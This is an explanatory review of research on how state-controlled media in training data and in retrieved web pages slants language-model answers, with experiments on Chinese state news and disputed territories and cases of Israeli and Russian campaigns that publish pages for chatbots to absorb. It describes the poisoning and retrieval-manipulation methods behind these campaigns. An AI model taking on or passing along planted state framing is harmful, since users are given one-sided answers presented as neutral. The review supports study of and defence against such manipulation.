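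Study 1 searched for these articles in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. A web page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. About 3.1 million Chinese-language pages matched, or 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Of the pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still train on most of the text.

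Companies don't publish their training data, so study 2 looked for traces of it in commercial models. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave the models the first ten words of each, and checked whether they produced the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic closely reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They reproduced common phrases from the rest of CulturaX at similar or lower rates. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the state articles' text, but it doesn't show that the text affected the slant of their answers.

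Study 3 tested that with an experiment. The researchers took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- news that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on the same topics and from the same dates
- web pages that matched neither the scripted articles nor the app

Every copy then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training. When the questions were in Chinese, a copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the articles had no effect.

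All three kinds of text made answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect. The comparison with other news on the same topics suggests that the government's wording matters, not only its choice of subjects. After 64,000 documents, the copy trained on scripted news called China's system a democracy, the copy trained on other state-controlled news called it a hybrid, and the copy trained on ordinary web pages called it an autocracy. Questions in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, also produced more favourable answers.

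The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on commercial models. Models retain recent training text most strongly, and here the state news came last, in a language the model handled poorly. Waight and colleagues got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1, but they describe the experiment only as evidence of a plausible mechanism.

### Asking in Chinese and in English

In study 4, GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated each answer so that nine assistants could compare the pair without knowing which language each had been written in. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the country 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing.

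The researchers repeated the test on four models, with a language model as the judge. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger models showed the effect more often. Correcting the judge's errors with a human sample made little difference.

Study 5 used questions that people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from conversations with ChatGPT and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model's answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

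A developer can influence a model's slant even more than the language does. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of the prompts. That comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the company's training data, its post-training, or the Chinese regulations it has to follow.

### The comparison of 37 countries

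Study 6 looked for the same pattern elsewhere. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, so that each country's own media would supply much of the text in that language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press was, the more often the models answered more favourably in its language than in English.

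The pattern did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China, so models are not simply more positive in some languages. It also held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison. The models in the *Nature* paper are now old, but in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers report that the findings held when they reran their analyses on current models, including GPT-5.5.

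Only study 3 changed what a model learned, so it is the only direct evidence that state media in training data causes slant. The audits in Chinese and English varied the language of the question. They show that language changes the answer, but not why it does, since Chinese text free of state influence might also be more favorable to China. The relationship with press freedom is a correlation between countries, which also differ in wealth and in how much they publish online. Waight and colleagues argue that state media is the best single explanation for all six results, but concede that each has other possible explanations.

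### From a government's image to a war

The mechanism should apply to wars, because governments at war also produce large amounts of consistent text, but the effects may differ in size. A model could describe the Russian government more favorably in Russian and still call its invasion illegal, so its answers about leaders and institutions would not show its position on the war.

The 37 countries also include Ukraine and Israel but not Russia or any Arab country, because Russian and Arabic have too many speakers in other countries. The results therefore don't show how models describe both sides of either war, each in its own language. There is some indirect evidence on Russia, because several models portrayed the Russian government more favourably in Chinese than in English. A country's media may therefore also affect how a model describes that country's partners. Chupilkin found that models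 lean less towards Ukraine in the languages of countries friendlier to Russia, which fits this explanation but is also a correlation.

Study 3 could be repeated for a war with few changes. Researchers would train one copy of an open-weight model on Russian state news and another on Ukrainian state news about the same events, using the same number of articles in the same language. They would then give both copies the same post-training and compare their slant scores. They would also train a third copy on unrelated news to measure how much extra training by itself changes the score.

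### How much state media there is on the web

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* was compiled from FineWeb, another large open collection of training text, so it also measures how much state media a model is likely to be trained on. State media supplied only 0.36% of the English pages in 2013, about 0.6% in early 2017 and 0.19% in 2025.

The kind of state media changed more. Outlets whose governments control what they publish supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The rest came from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The controlled outlets' share rose sharply after mid-2024, probably because many independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages. The researchers applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, which affects the figures, but the 2022 classifications give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

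State media's share is much larger in some other languages, such as Uyghur (17.8%), Belarusian (7.8%) and Arabic (5.3%). Controlled outlets supply most of the Arabic total. The share is only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, because those languages have so much other text online.

These figures count only pages on the outlets' own websites, so they miss copies elsewhere. In the Chinese study, 1.64% of pages contained state-coordinated text. If 12% of those pages came from known government or news sites, those sites supplied about 0.2% of all the Chinese pages. The two studies define state media differently, so the match with the 0.2% above is partly luck. Still, copies on other sites could make a government's text several times as common as a count of its websites suggests.

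For the war in Ukraine, the researchers compared Russian and Ukrainian state media. In English, they found 215,984 distinct articles from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics related to Crimea, 95% to 99% of the extracted facts came from the Russian side. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. The native-language collections were much closer in size, with 31,000 Russian articles and 17,951 Ukrainian ones, and yielded nearly the same number of facts.

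Chupilkin found that models lean towards Ukraine in all 112 languages tested, including English, where answers should favour Russia if the amount of state media decided a model's slant. Other English-language news is far more plentiful than either government's articles and may outweigh them, or post-training may counteract them. Counting articles can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Changing the pages a model retrieves

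Retrieved pages are easier to study because researchers can change them without retraining the model. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports an experiment in which four models from 2024 answered 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The models answered in the languages of the countries that claim each territory, either without retrieved pages, with pages from Wikipedia, or with articles from state media.

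In one version, a question in Russian retrieved only Russian state media and a question in Ukrainian only Ukrainian state media. In another, every question retrieved state media from all the claimants. The researchers also compared articles in the national languages with articles in English, which governments mostly aim at foreigners.

In every model, answers in different languages diverged more when the retrieved articles came from only one country than when they came from all the claimants. The divergence was greatest when the articles were in English. With those articles, the relative gap between languages in how often the answers agreed with Wikipedia was more than 100% for two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. Either English-language state media is more one-sided or the models follow English text more readily, and the experiment couldn't separate the two.

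Mixing the sources made answers more consistent but did not increase their agreement with Wikipedia, which the study used as its measure of accuracy. Retrieving from state media lowered agreement in eight of sixteen comparisons and raised it in two, while retrieving from Wikipedia itself raised it in seven of eight. Wikipedia is a convenient standard, but an answer that differs from it is not always wrong, because who a territory belongs to is partly a legal question.

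This is strong evidence that retrieved pages can cause slant, since the model and the questions stayed the same. It is weaker evidence of how much slant they cause in practice, because a real chatbot searches a web that contains far more than state media, and its users rarely ask it to name a territory's owner without explaining its answer.

### Articles written for chatbots about Gaza

If retrieved pages can change an answer, governments have a reason to publish pages for chatbots to retrieve. The best-documented case is Israel's, because American law requires companies that work for foreign governments to disclose their contracts. In 2025 Israel signed a $6 million contract with Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. Responsible Statecraft reported that the contract included "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

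Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the work aimed to influence chatbots, and defended it as transparent (*Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging*). In a June 2026 filing with the US Justice Department, Clock Tower X (2026) lists payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October, totalling $31.5 million. The filing describes a campaign against antisemitism in the United States and labels the payments "digital advertising", so it doesn't show how much of the money, if any, went towards influencing chatbots.

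A smaller campaign more plainly targeted chatbots. The Hanover Institute, a new think tank with no named researchers, published 124 reports in nine days in August 2026 (Wullman, *124 reports in nine days*, 2026). Many of the reports' titles are questions that people might ask a chatbot, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) traces the institute to Piro, an advertising agency working for the Israeli government, and puts the budget at $100,000. Piro's co-founder said the aim was to publish accurate, sourced facts and counter misinformation.

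Tests of whether models draw on the institute's articles have had mixed results. Piro reported that ChatGPT and other models did. Novara, a left-wing outlet critical of Israel, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity similar questions and found no sign that they used the articles. The Jerusalem Post found that Perplexity relied heavily on the institute when asked whether the Israeli army is the most moral in the world. That question is almost word for word the title of one of the institute's reports, so the articles may matter mainly when a user's wording matches theirs. None of these tests measured whether the answers became more favourable to Israel.

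### Russian claims where little else is available

The Pravda network, a group of sites that recycle Russian state news, is the usual example from the war in Ukraine. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network had 150 sites. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, inferred that the network was meant for chatbots rather than people. NewsGuard found in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers when asked about those claims.

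Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to figures quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The researchers attributed the references to data voids, which are subjects that few other sites cover, rather than to successful Russian manipulation of the models.

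Later studies found higher rates. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian front group under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

The highest rate comes from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), for which the Global Disinformation Index chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media did not. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated false or contested claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all the answers. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, Mistral gave answers ranging from a plain yes to a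 statement that there was no evidence.

The choice of questions could explain much of the difference between these studies. Suppose chatbots repeat Russian disinformation in 70% of answers about data voids and 5% of other answers. If 2% of users' questions about the war concern data voids, the overall rate is 6.3%. Nobody outside the companies knows the true proportion of such questions, and it may rise suddenly after an attack, before independent reporters arrive.

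A high rate also doesn't prove that planted pages caused the answers. Claude got the claim about Volnoye from Russia's defence ministry, through the ordinary state media outlets TASS and Sputnik. When GDI removed 191 suspect sites from Claude's search results, the number of answers in which those sites appeared fell from 30 of 34 to one. Yet about the same number of answers agreed with the claim, ten in one condition and thirteen in the other. The test had too few answers to rule out a moderate effect, but it is closer to what researchers need than a count of citations.

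A larger version could estimate the effect of a campaign such as the Hanover Institute's. Researchers would pair each question its reports target with a similar untargeted one, and ask a model both questions with the institute's site available and with it blocked. Suppose blocking the site lowers the average pro-Israel score from 0.30 to 0.22 on the targeted questions, and from 0.21 to 0.20 on the others. The estimated effect of the reports would be 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07. Blocking the site would not remove copies of the reports elsewhere, or anything the model had already learned from them in training.
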